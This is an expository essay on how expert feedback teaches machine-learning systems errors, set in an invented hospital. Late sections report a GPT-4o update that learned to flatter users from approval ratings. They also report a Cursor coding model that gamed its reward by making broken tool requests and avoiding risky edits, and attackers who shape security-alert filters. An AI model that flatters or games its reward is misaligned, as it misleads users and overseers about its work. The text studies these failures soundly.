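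Few doctors have a number in mind for how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy, but they can say how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This implies a risk threshold of 10%, which means the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

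Laidlaw and Russell show that the ratio can also be inferred from experts' decisions. If a doctor orders the blood test for patients with a 15% risk but not for those with an 8% risk, the doctor's threshold lies between the two, which means the doctor weighs a miss between 5.7 and 11.5 times as heavily as a false alarm. Patients with a risk of 1% or 90% provide almost no information, because nearly every doctor would make the same decision about them.

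The number of decisions needed grows in proportion to $1/(p_c \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error the hospital will accept in the threshold and $p_c$ measures how many cases lie close to the threshold. Halving the accepted error takes twice as many decisions. The simplest version of the method assumes that the doctor judges probabilities correctly and acts on them consistently, though Laidlaw and Russell extend it to some decision makers who ignore part of the evidence. The hospital should use decisions that doctors made before seeing the model's recommendation, since reviewers tend to follow recommendations they have seen.

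*Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* shows how the choice of threshold affects patients. Its model estimates the risk of significant prostate cancer from scans and blood tests. Compared with a fixed cut-off on an older measure, recommending a biopsy at a risk of 25% avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional cancers. A threshold of 30% avoided 65 biopsies but missed 6 more cancers. Of the 21 further biopsies avoided at the higher threshold, 15 were unnecessary, or 2.5 for each missed cancer. A doctor who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should therefore reject the higher threshold.

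### Health costs in place of health needs

A wrong target is harder to notice than a wrong threshold, because the model may predict it well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

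By that standard the model treated Black and White patients alike. At the median risk score, for example, care over the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting it. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score above which the software automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

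Of the patients above that score, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients rose to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure comes from a simulation, not from a corrected model in use. The researchers also trained three new models, each with a different target, and got smaller differences:

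| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target changed who received help much more than it changed the usual measures of performance. Standard tests would not have exposed the problem, because cost was the industry's normal target and the Society of Actuaries had used it to compare ten such products.

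Doctors could correct the selection case by case. For patients above the 55th percentile of risk, the system showed doctors information from the patient's record and asked them to consider enrolment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Randomly picking patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. Administrative factors also affected enrolment, but the doctors' individual decisions didn't make up for the wrong target.

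The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

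New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sells the software, to show that the software didn't discriminate or stop using it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the objection was that cost was the wrong thing to predict. That December, two senators asked two federal agencies and five large insurers what they were doing about such bias, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*.

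More inputs would not necessarily have helped. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used an artificial version of the same dataset to train two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the number of places in the programme. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but using it also favours people who can easily get care. An organisation should therefore check its target before it adds inputs.

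Checking the choice of target doesn't have to take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on this case and compared the three candidate targets using 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

### Detecting a missing goal from the corrections

Obermeyer and colleagues needed separate health data to find the wrong target. Researchers in robotics have tried to detect a similar fault from the corrections alone. In their experiments, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and a person pushes the arm when they don't like its path. The robot's program chooses the path $x$ with the lowest cost,

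$$C_\theta(x) = \theta_1 \Phi_1(x) + \theta_2 \Phi_2(x) + \dots$$

Each feature $\Phi$ measures something about the path, such as the cup's distance from the table, and its weight $\theta$ sets how much it matters. Earlier programs assumed that some set of weights explained every push. If a person turned the cup upright and no feature described its tilt, the program might change the weight on the distance from the table instead.

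Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let the program conclude that none of its objectives fits. They model the probability of a push $u$ as

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta \left( \theta \cdot \Phi(x_u) + \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2 \right)}$$

where $x_u$ is the path after the push and $\lambda \lVert u \rVert^2$ is the person's effort. If $\beta$ is large, people nearly always choose the push that best serves the objective. If it is close to 0, their pushes look random. Other methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but this one estimates it. When $\beta$ is low for every possible $\theta$, no objective the robot can represent explains the correction.

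For a single push, the researchers use an approximation:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda \left( \lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2 \right)}$$

$k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push, and $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose the only feature is the cup's distance from the table, with $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. A person pushes down with a force of 3 and slightly sideways with a force of 0.5. A push of 3 straight down would have had the same effect on the distance, so $\hat\beta = 2 / (2 \times (9.25 - 9)) = 4$. If the sideways force is 4 instead, most of the person's effort goes into something the feature doesn't measure, and $\hat\beta = 2 / (2 \times (25 - 9))$, or about 0.06.

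The program then changes its weights by

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \, w \, \big( \Phi(x_u) - \Phi(x) \big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $w$ is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the push lowers the distance feature by 3, the weight on distance rises by 0.3 when $w = 1$, but only by 0.03 when $w = 0.1$.

Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm. When the robot lacked the feature they were correcting, it behaved more as intended than it did with the older method. When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. This makes sense, since the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing and doesn't teach it to keep the cup upright.

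To teach the robot what is missing, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, add a second stage. If $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. For example, the person places the arm above a laptop and moves it away until the distance seems safe, then repeats this from other directions. A neural network learns a new feature $\phi$, between 0 and 1, that should fall along each trace. For any two positions $s$ and $s'$, the model gives the probability that $s$ has the higher value as

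$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Training makes this probability high whenever $s$ came earlier in the trace. The program adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to set the weight. A new feature isn't always necessary, so *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) first checks whether an existing feature is out of date, for instance because somebody has moved the laptop.

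The test can fail when two features are correlated. In one experiment, people tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, and some happened to keep it away from the laptop too. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person, so the program confidently attributed those movements to the laptop. Cost served as a proxy for illness in a similar way, since sicker patients usually cost more.

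Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose correcting a robot arm by moving the objects around it instead of the arm itself. In their test, a cup stood beside a laptop, and corrections to the arm's path did not show which of the two mattered. When the laptop moved and the arm's path stayed the same, one of their models learned that it was the laptop. The researchers produced these corrections themselves and have not yet tested the method with users. A hospital could do something similar by asking the doctor what would have to be different about the patient for the draft to be right. If the doctor answers, "She would have to be going home, not to a nursing home", the missing input is the patient's destination.

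The formula for $\hat\beta$ doesn't carry over directly to discharge letters, because a language model has no short list of features. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues also warn that when a robot has a richer set of objectives, almost any one correction fits some objective in the set, so the fault shows only when no single objective fits all of the corrections. This problem is worse for a language model, which can learn to reproduce nearly any edit. The hospital would have to check whether any one version of the system can satisfy most of a large batch of corrections.

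### Remedies and who can order them

The right remedy depends on what is wrong. The last column lists suggested decision-makers for the invented hospital. Real organisations may divide these decisions differently.

| What is wrong | Remedy | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the wrong thing | New target | Health needs instead of costs | The head of the clinical service, with the developer |
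| The system weighs mistakes wrongly | New threshold or cost weights | Book blood tests at 0.1 | The doctors responsible for the patients, with the managers who pay for the tests |
| The model lacks information | Added inputs | Draft letters after the morning's blood results arrive | The head of the clinical service, with whoever controls the data |
| The instructions describe the wrong output | Revised written specification | Put actions first | Ward doctors and family doctors together |
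| The system works only for some cases | Narrower area of use | No drafts after intensive care | The patient safety lead |
| No available version is good enough | Withdrawal | Doctors write the letters themselves | The medical director |

A ward doctor can reject a single draft but can't order any of these changes, so she needs a named person to whom she can report suspected faults. That person should be able to restrict or suspend the system at once, as in the framework by Gaube and colleagues, because finding a better target may take months.

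A hospital that buys its software usually can't change the target, because only the developer can retrain the model. It may still be able to adjust the threshold, limit where staff use the system or stop using it. In the United States, a 2024 rule against discrimination in health care, published in the Federal Register (2024), covers "patient care decision support tools". According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, each organisation covered by the rule must ensure that its own use of a tool doesn't discriminate, whatever the developer's obligations are. The government announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce parts of the rule that a court had struck down. But those parts concern the definition of sex discrimination, according to LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination*.

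Rewriting a specification can be quick when the experts control it themselves, as the university's security analysts did. It is slower when the goal is hard to put into words. Chen and colleagues give social norms and ethics as examples of things experts may want that are hard to turn into a precise loss function. The hospital can at least write down a few pairs of letters and explain which letter in each pair is better and why.

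### When experts disagree about the goal

Experts who disagree about a decision may disagree about the facts or about what matters. If one doctor thinks a patient's risk is 5% and another thinks it is 20%, data on similar patients can help settle who is closer. If both accept 15% but only one would order a test, they disagree about how bad it is to miss a case compared with ordering an unnecessary test, and data on outcomes won't show which of them is right.

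The disagreement may not affect the decision, however. In the kidney example, let a missed case be $r$ times as bad as an unnecessary test. Measured in unnecessary tests, the total harm is then $140 + 16r$ at a threshold of 0.1, $44 + 40r$ at a threshold of 0.3, and 924 if everyone is tested. The threshold of 0.1 does the least harm for any $r$ between 4 and 49, so a doctor who sets $r$ at 9 and one who sets it at 30 can both choose it. When comparing models, Vickers and colleagues likewise recommend looking for one that does best across the whole range of reasonable preferences.

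Experts may disagree even about the range of reasonable thresholds. Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before doing a prostate biopsy, while the nomogram study suggests that higher thresholds may suit patients who particularly want to avoid a biopsy or have a limited life expectancy. The choice depends largely on the patient's preferences. A parent of young children may want a biopsy at a risk that an older patient would rather live with, so the system should show the risk and let the doctor and patient choose the threshold.

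Some choices have to be the same for everyone, such as how many blood tests the laboratory can do in a week. Someone with the authority to make the choice should first hear from both the people who use the system and the people who bear the consequences. The specification should then record the decision, the reason for it and a review date. Otherwise each group will keep correcting the outputs towards its own goal, as the eye doctors did when they disagreed about washing hair after surgery.

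Averaging the two sides' corrections is rarely a good compromise. If family doctors want one page and ward doctors want four, a letter of two and a half pages may be too long for the family doctors and still leave out facts that the ward doctors consider essential. A list of actions on the first page, followed by the full summary, would give both groups what they need.

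## How feedback teaches a model systematic errors

Experts can agree on what a system should do and still teach it systematic errors. Random mistakes in their corrections mostly cancel out over thousands of cases, but if the mistakes tend in the same direction, a model trained on them learns them as if they were right. In a feedback loop, where a model's outputs influence its later training data, the model can also learn its own errors.

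### Habits that reviewers share

Suppose the hospital wants its letters to say how many days a patient will need to recover, and trains a model on its doctors' estimates. The doctors are cautious, so their estimates are too long by $b$ days on average. Individual estimates also scatter around that average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ days. If the hospital averages $n$ independent estimates, the mean squared error of the result is

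$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If estimates have a bias of 2 days and a standard deviation of 6 days, the average of nine has an expected squared error of 4 + 36/9 = 8, and the average of 900 has an expected squared error of 4 + 36/900 = 4.04. Adding more estimates removes nearly all of the scatter but doesn't reduce the bias.

Agreement among the doctors doesn't expose the bias, because their shared habit is part of why they agree. A model that fits their estimates perfectly will be two days too cautious, and will still score perfectly if the hospital tests it on more estimates from the same doctors. Similarly, the software that predicted health costs scored well as long as people tested it on costs. To find the bias, the hospital needs evidence from outside the group, such as the dates patients went back to work or estimates from doctors who trained elsewhere.

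### Cases that nobody checks

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer sees how well an applicant does the job only after hiring them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses both as examples of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the problem in fields including laboratory testing, child welfare, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

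Corrections have the same gap. Suppose the model drafts 1,000 letters, and the doctors carefully check only the 200 about complicated patients, where they find 40 errors. The error rate is 20% among the checked letters, and 4% overall if the hospital assumes that the other 800 are fine. Neither figure is a good estimate for all the letters. So the hospital picks 80 of the 800 at random, and a doctor finds 4 errors in them. Each of the 80 stands for ten letters, which gives an estimate of 40 + 4 × 10 = 80 errors, or 8%. In general, the estimate is

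$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{checked}} \frac{e_i}{p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of letters, $e_i$ is 1 if letter $i$ has an error and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ is the probability that somebody checks it.

The formula works only if every $p_i$ is above zero. If nobody ever checks letters about routine hernia operations, the other letters can't represent them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard adjustments for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision maker knew. Often the data leave some of that out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision makers such as judges, who may see information that never reaches the algorithm. Similarly, a doctor may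 read one letter more carefully because the patient looked unwell, a fact missing from the record. If a program picks the letters to check at random, the hospital knows each $p_i$ exactly and doesn't have to guess what the doctor noticed.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) tested this remedy with models that predict laboratory test results, so that doctors can skip tests whose result is already clear. Every skipped test is a missing label, so the models' measured performance differed from their actual performance in a simulated deployment. Adding some randomness to the alerts and then weighting the cases as above corrected the difference. The method worked without assuming that the data recorded every reason for a doctor's choice.

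Doctors' differing habits already give hospitals some accidental randomness. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person might have labelled a case that another left unlabelled. Suppose letters reach two doctors more or less by chance. The first checks 20 in every 100 and finds 3 errors. The second checks 60 in every 100, made up of the same kinds of letters and 40 others, and finds 8. The additional 40 letters then contain about 5 errors, or 12.5%, so the first doctor is leaving many errors uncorrected. The error rate among the 40 letters that neither doctor checks remains unknown.

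De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with experts' decisions where those decisions are consistent. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method of this kind in simulations modelled partly on a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is visible only if staff follow up a call. The method did best in every simulation except the one that represented its known failure mode. This weakness follows from the bias formula. Experts may decide alike because they share knowledge or because they share a habit, and the method can't distinguish the two from consistency alone.

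Sometimes a model controls which cases people see. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses 66,329 records from a coding tool to predict which suggestions programmers will reject, so that the tool can hide them. Suppose programmers would accept 30 of 100 suggestions, and the tool hides 40, including 4 they would have accepted. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 43% (26 of 60), but programmers get fewer useful suggestions, and the predictor gets no feedback showing that it was wrong about those 4. Showing a few of the hidden suggestions at random would bring that information back.

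### Reviewers who have seen the model's answer

Doctors who check a model's drafts are prone to anchoring, because they have already read its answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in two studies of people who checked an AI's answers. Participants knew the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language). They first chose an answer and stated their confidence, then questioned a version of GPT-3.5 freely and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the AI, when asked directly, was right on three of the four.

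Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI alone would have scored 75%. The average probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They moved towards the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though only about half as far as when it was right. The average shift would take somebody from 50% to 82% when the AI was right, and from 50% to 69% when it was wrong.

Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This didn't make them significantly more accurate overall, but in an unplanned analysis, they moved less towards the AI's answer and were right more often when the AI was wrong.

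The second study gave people much more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second estimate, searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. One group also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help people check its answer. That group scored 73% and the other group 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

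After their own research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, including when it was wrong. This happened even among the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's reasoning. Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more than those in the main study, and two of them beat all 106 of its participants. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result fits the idea that seeing the AI's answer brings everyone's accuracy closer to the AI's own.

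It made sense for people who knew little about Lojban or the law of evidence to follow the AI, but labels produced this way contain the AI's errors, so they are useless as corrections. Doctors should do better where they know something the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and concluded that much of its success probably came from such knowledge. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

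Anchoring also distorts tests. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The people who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they were more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. Grading the model against these labels raised its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some categories. A hospital that grades its model against edited drafts makes the same mistake, because the model wrote part of the answer key.

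Annotators don't always accept a model's suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators corrected many of a fixed model's suggestions, at least for certain types of tweets. The researchers were less sure that this holds for models that update on each person's labels. One annotator accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted, while another, whose model had changed less, accepted the most.

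The most direct countermeasure is blind review, in which the expert judges the case before seeing the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project that showed people the model's answer only after they had given their own. Seeing the answer then still helped them, because the model sometimes found examples they had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish doesn't look vegetarian.

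### How growing trust hides errors

Suppose the hospital's model makes an error in 10% of its letters, and the doctors catch 60% of these errors. The hospital then sees corrections in 6% of letters, and another 4% of letters enter the training data with their errors marked as correct. A year later, the doctors trust the system more and catch only 30% of the errors. Corrections now appear in 3% of letters, so the measured error rate has halved although the model hasn't changed. The share of letters with errors marked as correct has risen from 4% to 7%.

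Whether retraining helps depends on which errors the doctors miss. Take the original catch rate of 60%, and assume that each new model reproduces its labels exactly. If the doctors miss errors at random, every round of retraining removes 60% of those that are left. But suppose that 60% of the errors are wrong doses, which the doctors always notice, and 40% are missing medicines, which they never notice:

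| Model | True error, random misses | Measured error, random misses | True error, medicines always missed | Measured error, medicines always missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 6% | 10% | 6% |
| Second | 4% | 2.4% | 4% | 0% |
| Third | 1.6% | 1.0% | 4% | 0% |

In the last column the system appears perfect, although one letter in 25 is still wrong. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, analyse the general case and test it on two artificial datasets. When people use a model's predictions heavily and follow them closely, the differences between the predictions and the recorded data can shrink towards zero, because the data increasingly consist of earlier predictions. Corrections may therefore fall steadily because the model is improving or because reviewers have stopped checking its output.

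### When a wrong prediction makes itself true

A prediction can also change what happens to a patient. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intensive care model that wrongly classifies a patient as terminally ill. The staff switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The death makes the prediction look correct in the patient's record, which is then used to train the model at the next update.

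Adam and colleagues let $y$ be 1 if the patient would have died under ordinary care and 0 otherwise. The recorded outcome $\hat{y}$ is 1 if $y = 1$. It is also 1 with probability $p$ if $y = 0$ and the model raised a false alarm. They set $p = 1$, the worst case, in which staff always follow the model and every patient it wrongly flags dies.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients would die under ordinary care. The model flags 60 of them but also flags 10% of the other 900, producing 90 false alarms. In the worst case, all 90 of those patients die too. The record then contains 190 deaths, including all 150 flagged patients, so the alarms appear 100% correct even though only 40% of them identified patients who would have died under ordinary care.

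Adam and colleagues simulated yearly updates on about 31,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the MIMIC-III database, with a model that predicts death within 48 hours. They tested each update on the following year's patients, using the true labels. Several design choices affected how quickly the model deteriorated:

- The threshold that gave the best initial F1 score produced false alarms for 19% of the patients who would have survived. A threshold with a slightly lower score reduced this to 9%, and gave better performance on average after the first few years.
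- At a false alarm rate of 20%, large neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple model, because they have enough capacity to memorise wrong labels. Standard methods that limit memorising reduced the damage substantially.
- Updating more often did little harm if the training data kept all the old cases. If each update discarded older cases, frequent updates were worse, since wrong labels then made up a larger share of what remained.

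Finding the wrong labels afterwards was hard. On a second dataset, about credit risk, none of three methods found them better than chance. The most effective remedy on the hospital data was a crude one, which left out every new case that the model had flagged. The only deaths in the update data were therefore those of patients the model had missed.

The simulation exaggerates the danger, since doctors don't withdraw treatment based only on a program's prediction. When Adam and colleagues let only half of the false alarms come true, the model deteriorated less than one with half as many false alarms that all came true. Random human corrections therefore helped more than a stricter threshold. The usual silent trial before release wouldn't reveal any of these effects, because staff don't see the model's predictions and so the predictions can't influence outcomes.

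A correct prediction can also bias a model update if it leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes how this happens when an existing risk score already guides treatment and a new model trains on the results. Of the 60 patients to whom the hospital's kidney model gave a 40% risk, 24 would have worsening kidneys without an early blood test. If the tests and the treatment that follows prevent all but 3 of these cases, the recorded risk will be 5%, and a model trained on that record will put such patients below the 10% threshold. The system will then stop booking their tests, and more of them will have worsening kidneys again. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that leaving out outcomes the model may have influenced could reduce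 this kind of contamination.

### How much human data keeps a loop stable

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out when a model that trains partly on its own outputs will drift without limit. In their example, a model labels photographs of women in healthcare as "doctor" or "nurse". Nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two, and two thirds of the women in the training data are nurses, so the model is most accurate if it always answers "nurse", which is right 67% of the time. Users then post the labelled photographs online, and the developers collect them to train the next version. If the first dataset has 3,000 photographs, and people and the model each label 1,000 more, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 73%. With more such rounds, it approaches 83%.

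A model that answered "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would keep the share unchanged but be right only 56% of the time. A model that is more accurate on each case can therefore be less stable over many rounds.

Suppose that every round adds $m$ labels from people and $k$ from the current model, and that training never makes a model more biased than its data by more than $\delta$. The bias relative to the original human labels then stays below

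$$\frac{m + k}{m} \, \delta$$

however many rounds follow. The limit comes from a balance. If the data have settled at a bias of $B$, the model's labels have a bias of at most $B + \delta$ and the human ones have none. The mixture must again have a bias of $B$, so $B = \frac{k}{m+k}(B + \delta)$, which gives $B = \frac{k}{m}\delta$. Adding $\delta$ for the model itself gives the formula. With $\delta$ at one percentage point, equal numbers of human and model labels limit the bias to 2 points. Nine model labels for each human one raise the limit to 10, and without any new human labels there is no limit.

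Taori and Hashimoto's experiments broadly agreed with the theory. An image classifier with a skewed mix of labels stayed stable, while a model that describes who is doing what in a picture became much more biased about gender. When a language model trained on its own text, it produced more toxic language and more repetition. Both increased much less when the model sampled words according to their probabilities than when it searched for the most probable text.

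For the hospital, $m$ should count only letters doctors wrote without a draft. An edited draft is somewhere between a human label and a model label, depending on how carefully the doctor read it. Random choice may be acceptable for wording, but not for a dose. The formula also measures drift from the human labels, so it does not protect against a bias the doctors already had.

Later tests on language models have had mixed results. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a small model chose the more stereotyped of two sentences about gender 55.6% of the time. After further training on human-written text, the figure was 57.8%, and after a round of training on text the model had generated, it was 61.3%. In that last round, its score on a general knowledge test only fell from 42.1 to 42.0, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed the increase in stereotyping.

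*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports the more reassuring finding that when models were repeatedly trained to imitate the previous version's outputs, their traits mostly stayed the same or faded. Where a trait did grow, the text tended to break down into repeated fragments or strings of emojis, which are easy to notice. But the paper warns that a trait can easily grow if a company keeps updating a model on user feedback that rewards that trait. Unlike imitation, which copies good and bad answers alike, training on people's ratings favors some answers over others, and the same preference applies in every round.

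### Training on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

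A small change in how much approval counts toward the reward can teach a model to flatter. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the reward and quality for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.74. At 40%, the flattering one scores higher, 0.78 to 0.74. The order changes when approval counts for more than one third of the reward, even if nobody intended to reward flattery.

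OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of those positive signals. The trial was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them.

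OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery and will block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help with advice that people come to regret, but less with errors they never discover.

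Professionals also approve outputs for the wrong reasons. A ward doctor at the end of a shift may prefer a short, confident letter to one that lists three open questions. If the hospital trains the model to increase the share of drafts that doctors sign unchanged, it will reward letters that are easy to sign. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes a similar risk with stereotypes, which a model learns to reproduce if users reward them.

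Makers of coding assistants have looked for stricter measures than how often programmers accept a suggestion. Alongside the acceptance rate, GitHub reports accepted and retained characters, which count only if the programmer keeps the code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that accepted and retained characters rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12% with a new model. Retained code is better evidence of a good suggestion than merely accepted code, though it can contain a hidden fault for years.

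Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe what happened when Cursor trained its coding model on users' responses. In a comparison with real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Training also exploited two gaps in the way the company calculated rewards:

- Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. A broken request therefore protected the model from a bad score, and the model learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.
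- Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, so code that it didn't write couldn't lower its score. The model learned to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits, and the rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

The discarded examples were a case of selective labels in which the model's own behaviour determined which labels went missing. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are a safeguard, because they are trying to get work done and are harder to fool than an artificial benchmark. They note that this depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. Programmers find out fairly soon whether code runs, but a ward doctor may never hear that a patient took the wrong medicine at home, so the safeguard would be much weaker in the hospital.

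### Feedback from an attacker

Some people want the model to learn the wrong thing. *The Gold in Bias* describes how hostile messages from users made Microsoft's chatbot Tay racist. Few outsiders can correct a hospital's letters, but in computer security the attackers themselves cause some of the alerts.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 119 publications on software that filters and ranks security alerts. When analysts mark alerts as false, a system can use those labels to suppress similar alerts or adjust the detectors. The survey warns of suppression drift, in which the system gradually hides more than it should, and of attackers who may be able to control what it hides and so create a blind spot. Ndichu and colleagues present both as unsolved risks and don't report how often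 they occur. They also note that published studies of alert filters in real use seldom mention defences against deliberate evasion.

This kind of attack can work even when every label is correct. Suppose an intruder opens fifty harmless tunnels of the sort that students at the university often use. The analysts investigate each alert and correctly close it as harmless. The system learns to suppress such alerts, and the intruder then uses a tunnel to steal data. Even without a learning system, overworked analysts sometimes leave a similar gap by writing rules that suppress a whole type of alert.

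Random audits work poorly here because real attacks are rare. The survey cites one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to attacks. If a system suppresses 10,000 alerts a day and one of them is real, an analyst who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Regularly staging known attacks and checking whether the alerts still reach an analyst would be more effective. A security centre can also limit how much alerts from any one computer or account affect training, and let each suppression rule expire unless someone renews it.

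### What each check costs and reveals

Addressing most of the other biases requires some mixture of blind review, random audits, second opinions and checks against later outcomes. The times in the table are rough assumptions for the invented hospital.

| Check | What the hospital does | Cost | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review | A doctor notes the doses, diagnoses and actions from the record before reading the draft | About 10 minutes a letter | Anchoring | Habits that doctors share |
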